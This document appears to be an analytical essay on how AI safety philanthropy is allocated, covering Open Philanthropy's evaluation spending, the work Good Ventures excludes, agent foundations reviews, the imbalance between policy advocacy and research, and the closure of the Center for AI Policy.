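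People still repeat the 68% without its original total. *Coefficient Giving*, a page on the AI risk reference site Longterm Wiki, applies it to the $50 million, which would mean $34 million for evaluations. Open Philanthropy's own figure for benchmarks is $9 million lower than that.

### Field-building under another heading

Brian Tan made a different correction in the comments. Open Philanthropy funded a lot of technical safety training through a separate programme, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, and Barnes's filter had removed all of it. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, for instance, teaches the machine learning engineering needed for technical alignment jobs. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists the accelerator's July 2024 grant of about $318,000 under the capacity-building programme.

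The money missing from Barnes's count may exceed the count itself. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million as the 2024 total for technical safety, security and field-building together. Subtracting the $46 million for technical safety leaves $122 million for the other two. The post doesn't separate them or specify how much of the field-building was technical, so we can't add the right amount back to Barnes's figures. The choice of total greatly changes the share for benchmarks, whose $25 million is 54% of the technical safety budget and 15% of the wider one.

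Tan's point supports Barnes's finding that most of the money was investment. Barnes classes training as investment, so adding it would raise investment's share and lower that of evaluations. That makes the finding more robust than his 68% figure. However, it only describes the budget and doesn't show that the allocation was wrong. In a young field with few experienced researchers, a funder could reasonably put most of its money into training people and finding out how fast the danger is growing.

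### One call for proposals

Barnes noted that most of the evaluation grants came from the benchmark call, which offered between $300,000 and $3 million per project and closed in July 2024, after Open Philanthropy had committed $25 million. Open Philanthropy gave the same figure for all its benchmark spending that year, so this one call accounts for half or slightly more of the revised technical total. A companion call, for studies and forecasts of the effects of language models, closed in May 2024 with only $2 million committed, according to Coefficient Giving's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*.

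Cotra's account of understaffed teams suggests that very few people made the decisions. She led both the benchmark call and the funder's technical grantmaking, and during 2024 she chose to spend more time tracking AI capabilities, which was the purpose of the benchmarks. With so few staff, one grantmaker's interests and the timing of one call could give evaluations 68% of the budget even if the funder had never decided that they deserved that much.

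Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in its review of the year that spending on technical safety had been too slow. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people, including a failed search for an outside candidate to run the programme, but also disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. So the fall that Barnes found was partly deliberate. Berger came to think that the funder had been slow to see how progress in AI was making technical research more productive.

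That suggests Open Philanthropy had a low opinion of past technical research, but not necessarily a lasting preference for evaluations. Its next calls for proposals were mixed evidence of such a preference. In early 2025, its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* invited new proposals on capability evaluations, at $200,000 to $5 million each, while *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million for a wide range of technical work.

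## Work the largest funder does not pay for, including agent foundations

In December 2024, two months after Barnes looked for a gap in how one funder divided its money, Todd listed kinds of work that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, had stopped funding, did not fully fund or could not legally fund. He did not add up grants, but he suggested that other donors look for good projects in these areas.

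### What Good Ventures would not fund

Earlier in 2024, Good Ventures had announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. The foundation's leaders felt stretched too thin and wanted to fund fewer strategies, limited to ones they believed in and had time to engage with. They stressed that they had made the decision themselves, not Open Philanthropy's staff, that it did not reflect a judgment about the value of the grantees' work, and that they were very likely passing up significant opportunities. Moskovitz added in a later discussion that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer for him than capital.

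Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of what they had dropped, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a forum post from a few months later. So Todd used his own categories. The last column is an interpretation of his reasons.

| Work | Todd's reason | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation | Good Ventures recently stopped | Donor's choice |
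| Digital sentience and the regulation of explosive growth | Good Ventures recently stopped | Donor's choice |
| The rationality community, including LessWrong, Lightcone and MIRI | Good Ventures recently stopped | Donor's choice |
| High-school outreach, such as Non-trivial | Good Ventures recently stopped | Donor's choice |
| Many think tanks outside the US | They don't want to appear influenced by an American organisation | Recipients' choice |
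| Political campaigns | Foundations cannot contribute to them | Law |
| Technical non-profits, such as FAR.AI | Open Philanthropy funds them, but probably too little, partly because it struggled to hire | Staff |
| Nuclear security | Less cost-effective on average than work on AI | Assessment |
| Most agent foundations work | Below Open Philanthropy's funding bar | Assessment |

The rationality community is a network of people interested in better reasoning, many of whom write on LessWrong, and Lightcone Infrastructure runs that site.

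The remedy depends on why Open Philanthropy does not fund the work. A European think tank that avoids American money needs a European donor, even if Open Philanthropy's budget grows. The technical non-profits mainly needed Open Philanthropy to hire more grantmakers, which Todd noted it had recently done.

Some work that lost Good Ventures' support could still get money from other donors. Muehlhauser wrote that his team had searched for years for right-of-centre projects on AI policy, and that other donors had millions of dollars available for them, perhaps tens of millions. He thought the shortage was of good proposals rather than money. One critic replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do such work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $518,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation and about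 the same for Lightcone. By October 2025, Good Ventures had become open to funding work on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work.

### A quarter of the money and a higher bar

Todd guessed that many organisations in these categories had access to only about 25% of philanthropic funding. That fits McAleese's count for 2024, in which donors other than Open Philanthropy gave 28% of philanthropic funding.

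Todd also estimated that in SFF's 2024 round these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher, presumably compared with groups Good Ventures would fund. He gave no calculation for either estimate, so both are best read as impressions he formed after weeks of comparing applications.

In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, another recommender in the same round, explains how SFF arrives at a funding bar. Each recommender estimates how much good successive dollars would do at each applicant. A program then goes through the recommenders in turn, giving each one's next $1,000 to the applicant where they think it would do the most good, until their budgets run out. The good a recommender expects from their last $1,000 is in effect their bar.

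Suppose Good Ventures' bar is 5 units of good per dollar. With Todd's multiple of 1.5 to 3, a group that Good Ventures won't fund has to clear a bar of between 7.5 and 15 units. A think tank with a proposal worth 6 units per dollar would get the money if Good Ventures were willing to fund the group, but otherwise would get nothing, even at the low end of Todd's range. If an excluded think tank had a proposal worth 10 units per dollar, it would get funded at a multiple of 1.5 but not at 3. A donor who moved $1 million from a grant at Good Ventures' bar to one at the higher bar would raise the good done from 5 million units to between 7.5 million and 15 million.

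The multiple also implies something about how much good work the excluded categories contain. Suppose again that the value of the next dollar in a category is a<sub>k</sub> / x, so that returns fall as spending x grows. Let s be the share of all the money that excluded groups should ideally have, and g the share they actually get. Their bar is then higher than everyone else's by a factor of

R = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − g) / g]

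If every donor other than Good Ventures gave only to excluded groups, g would be 25%. A multiple of 1.5 to 3 would mean those groups should have between a third and a half of all the money. If the other donors split their giving evenly between excluded groups and other groups, g would be 12.5%, and the same multiple would mean the excluded groups should have between 18% and 30%.

Both ranges are well above the 10% ceiling on what Good Ventures gave up in any focus area. If 10% were the right share and g were 12.5%, R would be about 0.8, and the excluded groups would have slightly too much money. Todd's list is much broader than the foundation's exits, so 10% is probably too low. But accepting his multiple means accepting that these categories should get a large part of the field's money, and the restrictions alone don't establish that.

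The size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round is better evidence. *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated that the fund would distribute $5 million to $15 million. The recommendations came to $19.01 million, or $19.86 million after adding early grants that turned out larger than the recommenders' final figures. The funder spent more than planned after seeing the proposals, which shows that the funder thought additional grants were worth making.

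Zvi had the same impression as Todd. In 2021, his first time as a recommender, he saw few great opportunities and could fund all the good ones. In 2024 he had more than twice as many applications, and they were consistently better. Part of the improvement came from a new requirement that applicants normally win at least $10,000 from another set of grantmakers before the recommenders considered them.

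The round doesn't show that restrictions caused the shortage. MATS, which Open Philanthropy has also supported, got $639,000, more than the Foundation for American Innovation. Zvi attributed the pressure to growth, as almost every organisation wanted to expand. If he is right, a Good Ventures without restrictions would have eased the shortage but not ended it.

*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* lists the groups that would have received more money if SFF's budget had been $5 million or $10 million larger. SFF simulated these budgets using the values that its recommenders had already entered. Todd warned that the list wasn't very reliable, because recommenders had thought less carefully about grants at that margin.

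Todd's suggestions for donors included the Center for AI Safety, which was getting nothing from Open Philanthropy, and Non-trivial, which was $1 million short. He also suggested groups outside the excluded categories, such as MATS and Apollo Research, but no agent foundations group. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that the post had persuaded him to sell $200,000 more of his OpenAI shares so that he could donate quickly.

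### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is a hard case for Todd's approach because it falls under two of his headings. He put MIRI, where the research began, with the rationality community that Good Ventures had stopped funding, but he put most agent foundations work with the organisations that Open Philanthropy had judged below its bar.

An outside donor should treat these cases differently. If Good Ventures excludes a group for its own reasons, Open Philanthropy's staff may still think highly of the group, and a donor without the same restrictions can fund it on their advice. But if the staff examined the work and found it unpromising, a donor who funds it is betting that the staff were wrong.

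Open Philanthropy's staff did examine this work, and in 2016 they published a long account of why they were giving MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations. MIRI had submitted five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and the fifth was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy divided the reviews among four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

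Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Together, the five pieces were roughly what the advisers might expect from a bright graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. The one clear exception was a paper on how a theorem prover can reason about itself, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to reducing risk. They agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, within 20 years.

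This review comes closer to measuring marginal value than any of the tallies. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It had also asked for work by newer staff, partly to see what another new hire would contribute. It gave $500,000, a sixth of the total it had considered. Its reasons for making the grant included doubt about its own verdict, the value of having some researchers who think differently from the rest of the field, and MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem.

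Open Philanthropy acknowledged several weaknesses in its verdict. It called its low estimate of the agenda's potential particularly tentative. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, an unfavourable review of the papers is weak evidence about the quality of the research.

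In 2017 Dewey gave his own view of the part of the agenda that aims at a complete, principled description of how an ideal agent should reason. He gave a mature version of this research about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI. He had found no case in which such a description had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system, and he thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He still wanted someone to fund a modest amount of the research, since few other funders would, and thought MIRI was about the right size.

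Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied that any system reasoning realistically about the physical world has to handle logical uncertainty as well as ordinary uncertainty about facts. Without a basic theory of this, he argued, developers will have to guess at key design decisions, and small early mistakes can be very hard to undo. His example was a choice in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He also cited Turing, Shannon and Bayes, whose theories engineers later used.

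Dewey and Soares disagreed mainly about whether this theory would apply to the systems that companies build, rather than about whether theory is ever useful. The reviewers' view has mostly held up since 2016, because the most capable systems still come from deep learning. A supporter can still predict that theory will matter more as systems outgrow human supervision, but nobody has built such systems yet.

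*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, a more recent critique by someone who has helped several organisations raise money, argues that Open Philanthropy relies too much on credentials and other visible signs of quality. It recommends hiring some of the very few people able to evaluate conceptual research on its technical merits. It also argues that much of the work on evaluations and interpretability cannot scale to AI far more capable than people. The criticism about credentials fits the 2016 review poorly, since alignment researchers read the papers in detail. It may be fairer to the understaffed team of 2024, which would have had trouble repeating such a review.

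Good Ventures' restrictions don't apply to SFF, so SFF's grants offer a partial check. In the 2024 round, the six recommenders on the main track gave nothing to MIRI, Eisenstat Research Directions or the Topos Institute. The last two do mathematical work in or near agent foundations. Three other recommenders, on a track that put more emphasis on freedom, gave the three groups a total of $370,000, about 2% of the round. One of them, Zvi, thought more money for agent foundations still had very large expected value because he was unsure when and how advanced AI would arrive. But he emphasized it less than in 2021 because he had come to think that time was short.

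So agent foundations also did badly with a funder that was free to support it. That suggests it gets little money more because of how funders assess it than because they exclude it. But these assessments were much shallower than the one in 2016. Zvi had well over 100 applications to consider and read most of them once. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for donors, Zvi (2025) gives groups doing mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations their own section, but warns that he did not have time to investigate every promising applicant seriously.

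According to a commenter on LessWrong, MIRI's own leaders have decided that the technical research it used to pay for is not worth more money. Another commenter agreed about that research but objected to dismissing all of agent foundations. He was still hopeful about newer lines of theory, including natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to divide the world into the same concepts. Funding for MIRI is therefore a poor measure of funding for agent foundations, since Good Ventures could lift its restriction on MIRI without any money going to the research. Donors have the best case for disagreeing with Open Philanthropy about theoretical work that didn't exist in 2016, because its reviewers could not have judged it then.

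### Open Philanthropy's own appeal for other donors

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, itself argued that other donors could correct its mistakes and that there were very likely high-impact gaps they could fill. Its newsletter named the writers as Berger and Liz Givens, its director of partnerships (Open Philanthropy, 2025). They described the slow growth of its technical safety grants as a blind spot, and were glad that AISTOF had been making grants in that area before Open Philanthropy caught up. They did not mention agent foundations.

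They also argued that the source of a grant can matter as much as the amount, especially in policy. A right-of-centre group gains from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy gains from European ones. So for some groups on Todd's list, a dollar from a well-matched donor would do more good than a dollar from Good Ventures, even if Good Ventures had no restrictions.

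Many of the funder's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Todd thought that organisations eligible for Good Ventures' money often got 80% of their funding from it, which he called an extreme degree of centralisation. A group with a $1 million budget, including $800,000 from Good Ventures, would have to raise another $600,000 elsewhere to bring that share down to half without losing any of the money. After that, each further outside dollar would let it accept one more from Good Ventures, which Coefficient Giving described as an implicit match.

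A donor should subtract from the matched dollar's value what Good Ventures would otherwise have achieved with it, probably through a grant near its bar. If the grantee's work is worth 8 units per dollar and the bar is 5, the match adds 3 units to the 8 that the donor's own dollar achieves.

Open Philanthropy said it could usually offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, which overlaps with Todd's estimate of 1.5 to 3 times. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the two figures measure different things. Todd estimated the bar that excluded groups had to meet, while Open Philanthropy described grants it had picked out for donors, which should be better than those that just meet the bar. Both figures also come from people urging others to give.

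The concentration of funding that worried Todd persisted in 2025, when, by Manifund's rough estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of what the listed funders gave.

*An Opinionated Review* proposes that Open Philanthropy publish a list of the grants that its staff consider good but cannot make because Moskovitz doesn't want to fund them. Other donors could then find these gaps without having to guess from categories like Todd's. The October 2025 article gives only one example, some conservative policy groups, and offers tailored recommendations to donors who give at least $250,000 a year.

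## Claims that policy advocacy is neglected

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in 2023 with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. By spring 2025 most of the field's institutional donors had turned it down, and Green-Lowe, its executive director, began *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post series arguing that funders paid for too much research on AI governance and too little advocacy. CAIP later closed for lack of money, but people who argue for funding advocacy still rely on his figures.

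### The head count

To get his ratio of three researchers to one advocate, Green-Lowe searched the public websites of organisations working on US AI governance, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted their staff by job title. Researchers, fellows and policy analysts went into one group. Government relations associates, communications directors and engagement specialists went into the other. He split managers and support staff between the groups according to the work they supervised or supported, and counted people as half-time if they seemed to work on other topics too. This gave him the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates:

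202.5 / 55.75 = 3.6

His "three to one" rounds this down. He was confident that the true ratio, by his method, was between 3 and 4.

He left out technical safety researchers, field-builders, government employees, most professors and students, and people who want to leave decisions about AI entirely to individual companies. Some of his other exclusions were more debatable. He omitted CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs, Epoch's 22 because they mostly study trends in AI, and 64 researchers at three British groups, although he thought British governance research was often useful in the US. The table shows how much each choice matters. Its last row is his own allowance for researchers who do some advocacy, which assumes they spend 10% of their time on it and are half as effective per hour as professionals.

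| Count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Adding CAIP's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Adding Epoch's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Adding the 64 British researchers | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Allowing for researchers' own advocacy | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |

Researchers outnumber advocates in every row, so the direction of the imbalance is fairly certain. Its size is less certain because policy analysts may both write papers and brief congressional staff, and the 10% allowance for such briefing is a guess. Green-Lowe kept his list of names private because some organisations avoid public attention, though he offered to show it to people with a good reason. Anyone else who wants to check his sorting has to repeat the search, which took him a few hours.

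The figure of 3.6 appears again in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that does advocacy. The figure is Green-Lowe's 2025 count with less rounding, so it can't show whether the imbalance lasted into 2026. The essay also applies the ratio to the roughly 500 people who work on AI safety governance outside technical research, and concludes that only about a fifth of them are "knocking on doors", although Green-Lowe counted only people working on US policy.

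A ratio of people can't be converted directly into a ratio of money, because salaries and other costs differ. Later in 2025, a former CAIP employee tried to estimate how much money goes to advocacy. Based on public grant records, the employee estimated that less than 2% of AI safety grants went to direct advocacy, mainly lobbying by 501(c)(4) groups, then widened the estimate to 1% to 15% to allow for unreported gifts. Someone familiar with the field's funding suggested 2.5% as a best guess, which would be $20 million a year if total spending was $800 million. But the former employee thought total spending could be from $400 million to $2 billion. Combining the ends of both ranges gives between $4 million and $300 million for advocacy, so the $20 million figure is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

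### Why Green-Lowe wants more advocates than researchers

Green-Lowe's case against the ratio starts from the idea that AI governance research helps mainly by making advocates more effective. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. If 1,000 builders have a year to cover 300 acres with houses, a full-time surveyor is well worth having. With only two workers, neither should spend the year surveying, because the other could build only a couple of houses, however good the plan.

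A simple formula makes the assumptions clearer. Suppose A advocates each achieve an amount R<sup>β</sup>, where R is the number of researchers and β measures how much research helps. The total is then A × R<sup>β</sup>, and

value of one more advocate / value of one more researcher = R / (βA)

At Green-Lowe's ratio, with β at 0.5, another advocate is worth about seven times as much as another researcher. The split is best when the ratio of researchers to advocates (R / A) equals β, so advocates should outnumber researchers whenever β is below 1. The present ratio would be right only if β were 3.6, which would implausibly mean that doubling the number of researchers made every advocate about twelve times as effective.

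The formula leaves out everyone else who uses research. Civil servants, legislators' staff and people at AI companies also read policy papers, and Green-Lowe did not count any of them as advocates. If 200 such people each got as much from the research as an advocate does, and β stayed at 0.5, another advocate would be worth only about 1.6 times as much as another researcher. So the case depends heavily on how many officials and company staff already act on research without an advocate bringing it to them.

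Green-Lowe thinks most AI policy research is too remote from any decision. He ranks work by its distance from changing AI companies' incentives. Passing a law is at level 0, persuading officials to pass it is at level 1, and drafting it is at level 2. Commenting on someone else's proposal, or suggesting an idea that nobody has drafted, is at level 3. General analysis is at level 4, and his example is a 73-page RAND paper on whether AI could cause human extinction, which mostly recommends further research. He would have 10% or 20% of the field drafting and most of the rest doing advocacy.

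One reader liked the general argument but was less sure about the levels. Another objected that people who are good at AI research are rarely good at political persuasion, so the field can't simply move researchers into advocacy. Green-Lowe replied that he had no complaint about technical research and was comparing advocacy only with governance research, and the reader agreed.

That settled the misunderstanding, but the same problem applies to governance researchers. Green-Lowe himself writes that the best advocates are usually extroverts who quickly sense how strangers feel, and that people who choose advanced research rarely have those traits. He still wants as many researchers as possible to retrain. If most of them would make poor advocates, funders would have to find new people, which takes longer than redirecting grants.

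### Evidence that politicians need persuading

Green-Lowe also reports that in December 2024, his staff found at least five congressional offices that were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. His staff also found that a member of the House did not know that people can't simply read a large language model to see how it works. Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. These are a lobbyist's anecdotes, but they are better evidence of marginal value than the ratio is, because they describe something that the next meeting could change.

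*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that senior officials at the European Commission held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. It also reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". A reader then used a language model to search the submissions for the idea instead of the word, and found that 108 of them, or 7%, raised losing control of AI or similar concerns. The head of CeSIA accepted the correction but replied that fewer than 1% discussed such a loss of control as a threat to humanity's survival.

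The same essay cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of what political will could achieve. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies and governments try roughly as hard as they do now. With a strong international agreement, he first put it at 7%, and later at 19%. Even at 19%, the agreement would cut the risk by more than half. But the estimates don't show how much another $1 million for advocacy would raise the chance of such an agreement.

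Research on persuasion suggests that a little advocacy may do almost nothing. The essay cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. The essay concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from independent people, and that funders should not reject an advocacy group because another already does similar work. If that is right, returns to advocacy may rise before they fall, and small grants to new groups could have little effect unless funders are prepared to keep paying for years.

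### Policies that nobody has drafted

Green-Lowe lists eleven "orphaned" policies as further evidence that research has outpaced advocacy. Researchers had proposed these policies, often several years earlier, but in his view nobody had written them up in enough detail for legislators to use, and no advocate was promoting them. He gives the example of monitoring computing power. Researchers can explain why monitoring would be good policy, but politicians are too busy to write a bill themselves, so the idea makes no progress until someone else drafts one.

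The list is a better argument than the head count against more research of the same kind, because it identifies work that nobody has used yet. But it gives no reason to think that these policies would pass with more support. Part of the missing work is also drafting, which Green-Lowe thinks needs far fewer people than advocacy does. Some of the policy analysts he counted as researchers could probably do it.

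Outsiders might not know if someone had drafted one of these policies. When Michael Dickens looked for groups that write AI safety bills, he could name three, including the nearly defunct CAIP. He warned that he might have missed others, because people often keep draft legislation private. But someone who had helped write such bills told him that few people did it and that more should.

### The people who assess the grants

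Green-Lowe suspects that funders prefer research because most of their staff come from it. In his sixth post he reviewed the public biographies of the people who assess AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. He found one clear expert in political advocacy. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each, and ten people with a little political experience as 15% of an expert each:

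1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

A similar calculation gave him 19 researchers, almost four for every advocacy expert. He thought this was a very promising explanation for the roughly three-to-one split among the people they fund.

The two ratios look alike partly because of how he set the weights. He counted a recent graduate as a full researcher, reasoning that university had shaped most of their experience, but counted someone with a year in politics as 15% of an advocate. Some of the borderline cases were unfilled jobs at Longview. The funding priorities could also explain the hiring, rather than the reverse, because a funder that has decided to support research has good reason to hire people who can judge it.

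One comparison between funders does fit his account. He rated SFF above average for political expertise, and SFF was the funder that backed CAIP repeatedly. But SFF also differs from the others in many other ways, including how it chooses grants and whose money it gives away.

Green-Lowe sent drafts of both posts about grantmakers to all five funders. Several corrected factual errors, but none answered the main criticism to his satisfaction. One grant manager replied that making such complaints publicly could make it harder to recruit people with political experience.

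His last post criticises how AI safety funders assess proposals. He had spent five years helping about 30 counties choose which homelessness services to fund. A programme there might earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing the housing it had promised. AI safety funders had given CAIP no comparable criteria. He still did not know how many bills Open Philanthropy thought an organisation like his should have influenced for $2 million, or how many meetings it should have held. He wrote that if he had known in 2023, he might have changed CAIP's work or turned the money down.

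Written reasons for rejecting CAIP would have been more useful than a points system, because they would have shown whether funders objected to advocacy in general or only to this organisation. A points system would not have shown whether advocacy was better than research, since nobody can count the catastrophes that a meeting prevented in the way that the counties could count homes provided.

### The closure of CAIP

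That question matters because CAIP's closure is Green-Lowe's most vivid example. The former employee who later estimated advocacy spending also wrote a fuller account of what went wrong. In two years CAIP held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached over 150 of them. Congressional offices accepted its changes to three draft bills, including one that expanded the powers of a safety office. CAIP also drafted its own bill, which would have required licences and independent audits for advanced AI. The former employee admitted that nobody really knew how much difference this work had made.

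CAIP closed partly because of internal problems. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. Several people familiar with AI safety funding thought problems like these explained donors' refusals more than any general opposition to advocacy did. The former employee began the account believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but gave up that view while writing it. As far as the former employee knew, every funder that turned CAIP down had at least looked briefly at its proposal.

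One reader objected that CAIP's mistakes might explain one refusal, but SFF was the only large funder to support it. The reader thought that the other funders' dislike of advocacy about existential risk must have played a big part. The former employee revised their view to say that funders did support some advocacy but set a very high bar for it. That fits the evidence better than a general refusal, since Open Philanthropy had recommended $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a large Washington advocacy group, in August 2024.

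One rejected organisation is too little evidence to judge whether the bar for funding was too high. Green-Lowe warned that closing CAIP would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to gain attention. Those are real harms, but a funder could reasonably accept them if it thought another group would use the money better.

### Dickens's report and the source of the 10%

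Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Dickens to look for neglected projects across AI safety and governance. Rethink Priorities prepared the executive summary of Dickens's resulting report, *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps* (2025), and Dickens edited it. The summary appears to measure the funding gap, with "quick estimates" suggesting that funding for putting safety ideas into practice is less than 10% of funding for all research.

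Dickens is more cautious in his own text. He writes that he did not seriously try to estimate how much work goes into research compared with policy and advocacy, though he had the impression that research received much more money. He also thinks that policy research gets far more than policy advocacy, and cites Green-Lowe's head count as support.

That count alone doesn't yield the 10% figure. Green-Lowe found 55.75 advocates and 202.5 researchers, or 28% as many advocates as researchers. At the same cost per person, getting below 10% would require adding more than 355 technical researchers, whom Green-Lowe left out. There may well be that many, so the 10% could be right. But most of the gap would then come from spending on technical safety research, which Green-Lowe wasn't complaining about. The summary also compares research with "implementation", which includes drafting and communications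 as well as lobbying.

The summary differs from the text elsewhere too. It gives a 25% to 75% chance of transformative AI within 5 to 10 years, while Dickens gives the same chance for 5 years. It also puts work on AI and animals at less than 5% of AI safety resources, while Dickens writes only that this work gets "much less than 20%" as much money as AI safety. The summary's percentages are best treated as rough impressions.

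Dickens had three months, so he limited his survey from the start to advocacy about existential risk and to AI's effects on animals. He therefore did not reach his view of advocacy by comparing it with the rest of the field. He chose advocacy partly because it seemed neglected, and he doubted he would have recommended any alignment research even if he had looked into it. He had already favoured advocacy for slowing AI down in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. He writes that he has no background in policy.

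His stronger argument is that much research on AI governance will come too late to use if transformative AI arrives within five years. Ideally, he writes, researchers would spend 10 to 20 years working towards a consensus on how to govern AI, and advocates would then promote it. This argument does not depend on Green-Lowe's ratio, but a reader who expects slower progress should find it less persuasive.

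Dickens also found that few groups were doing the work. He lists seven that talk to policymakers about existential risk from AI, some of which have at most one full-time person doing so. But money alone may not provide the right people. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book he cites, found that most factors could not predict whether lobbying would succeed, but that one of the best predictors was how many of a side's lobbyists had previously worked as policymakers. A group's recruitment plans are therefore at least as important to a donor as its budget.

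### AI and animal welfare

The second gap in Dickens's report is work to make advanced AI go well for animals. His basic argument is that AI which follows human wishes has perhaps an 80% chance of being good for animals, which leaves a 20% chance that it won't be. This work gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety, and returns may fall in proportion to spending, so he infers that the next dollar does more good on this work than on AI safety.

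With the summary's figure of 5% for the animal work, the calculation would be

(20 / 100) / (5 / 100) = 4

so a dollar for animals would do four times as much good as a dollar for AI safety. But this treats the 20% as a measure of how important the animal work is compared with AI safety. To make that comparison, we would also need to know how likely misaligned AI is, how bad each outcome would be, and how far money could prevent it. Dickens presents the argument as extremely basic, and he still thinks that the animal work is probably less important overall.

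One of the specific projects he has in mind is to persuade AI companies to consider animal welfare when they train their models, for example by testing how the models treat animals. People at AI companies told him that this was not especially difficult and that one leading company already used such a test. He also sees a serious weakness in the idea, which is that if today's training methods can't make a far more capable AI safe for people, they probably can't make it kind to animals either.

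Dickens does not treat neglect as sufficient reason to fund something. He thinks the welfare of digital minds and some other long-term problems are even more neglected than misalignment, but he left them out because he saw little hope of solving them before transformative AI arrives.

### Lobbying money and the 501(c)(4) gap

In 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum urged donors to give to political advocacy instead of AI safety research. It compared the more than $100 million the AI industry spent lobbying the US government in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which it called the biggest 501(c)(4) in AI safety.

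The first figure is for 11 large technology companies and appears to cover all their federal lobbying, on any subject, while the second is for one organisation. The ratio between them is about 340 to 1, but OpenAI alone spent $2.99 million, about ten times as much as the Action Fund, and Nvidia spent $4.95 million, about 16 times as much. The safety side also has more money than the Action Fund's $310,000. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that promotes AI safeguards, although that is the size of the donation, not what the group spent on lobbying.

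Industry clearly spends more, but we can't infer from the size of the difference what another dollar of safety lobbying would achieve. The post gives several examples of industry winning after heavy lobbying, including the 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Dickens is more hopeful about the same bill. He thinks a similar law may be achievable because SB 1047 passed the legislature and was stopped only by the governor. Neither reading shows how much the lobbying affected the result.

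The post's author also tried to show that Coefficient Giving neglected policy, and searched for "policy" in a list of 158 grants the funder made in 2025, finding three. A reader pointed out five more worth over $1 million each, to GovAI, the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, the Center for a New American Security, Global Shield and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and thought there might be others. The author conceded that the search was not very reliable, but replied that the main concern was 501(c)(4)s and that all five recipients seemed to be 501(c)(3)s.

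The correction refutes the claim that the grants included almost no policy work, but leaves open the claim about groups that may lobby freely. It also shows why a donor shouldn't assume that one kind of non-profit does research and the other does advocacy. The reader's list said the Global Shield grant was for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. Dickens made the same objection in the comments, naming PauseAI and Palisade among the 501(c)(3)s that do advocacy. The author agreed that the kind of work mattered more than legal status, but defended the legal distinction because it affects who can give.

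A private foundation that gives to a 501(c)(4) can pay only for non-partisan work and must follow extra rules on how the group spends the money, so many foundations avoid such gifts. Many donor-advised funds and corporate matching schemes can't make them at all. The former CAIP employee estimated that such restrictions make about 38% of US giving unavailable to 501(c)(4)s. Individuals can give freely, but they lose the tax deduction.

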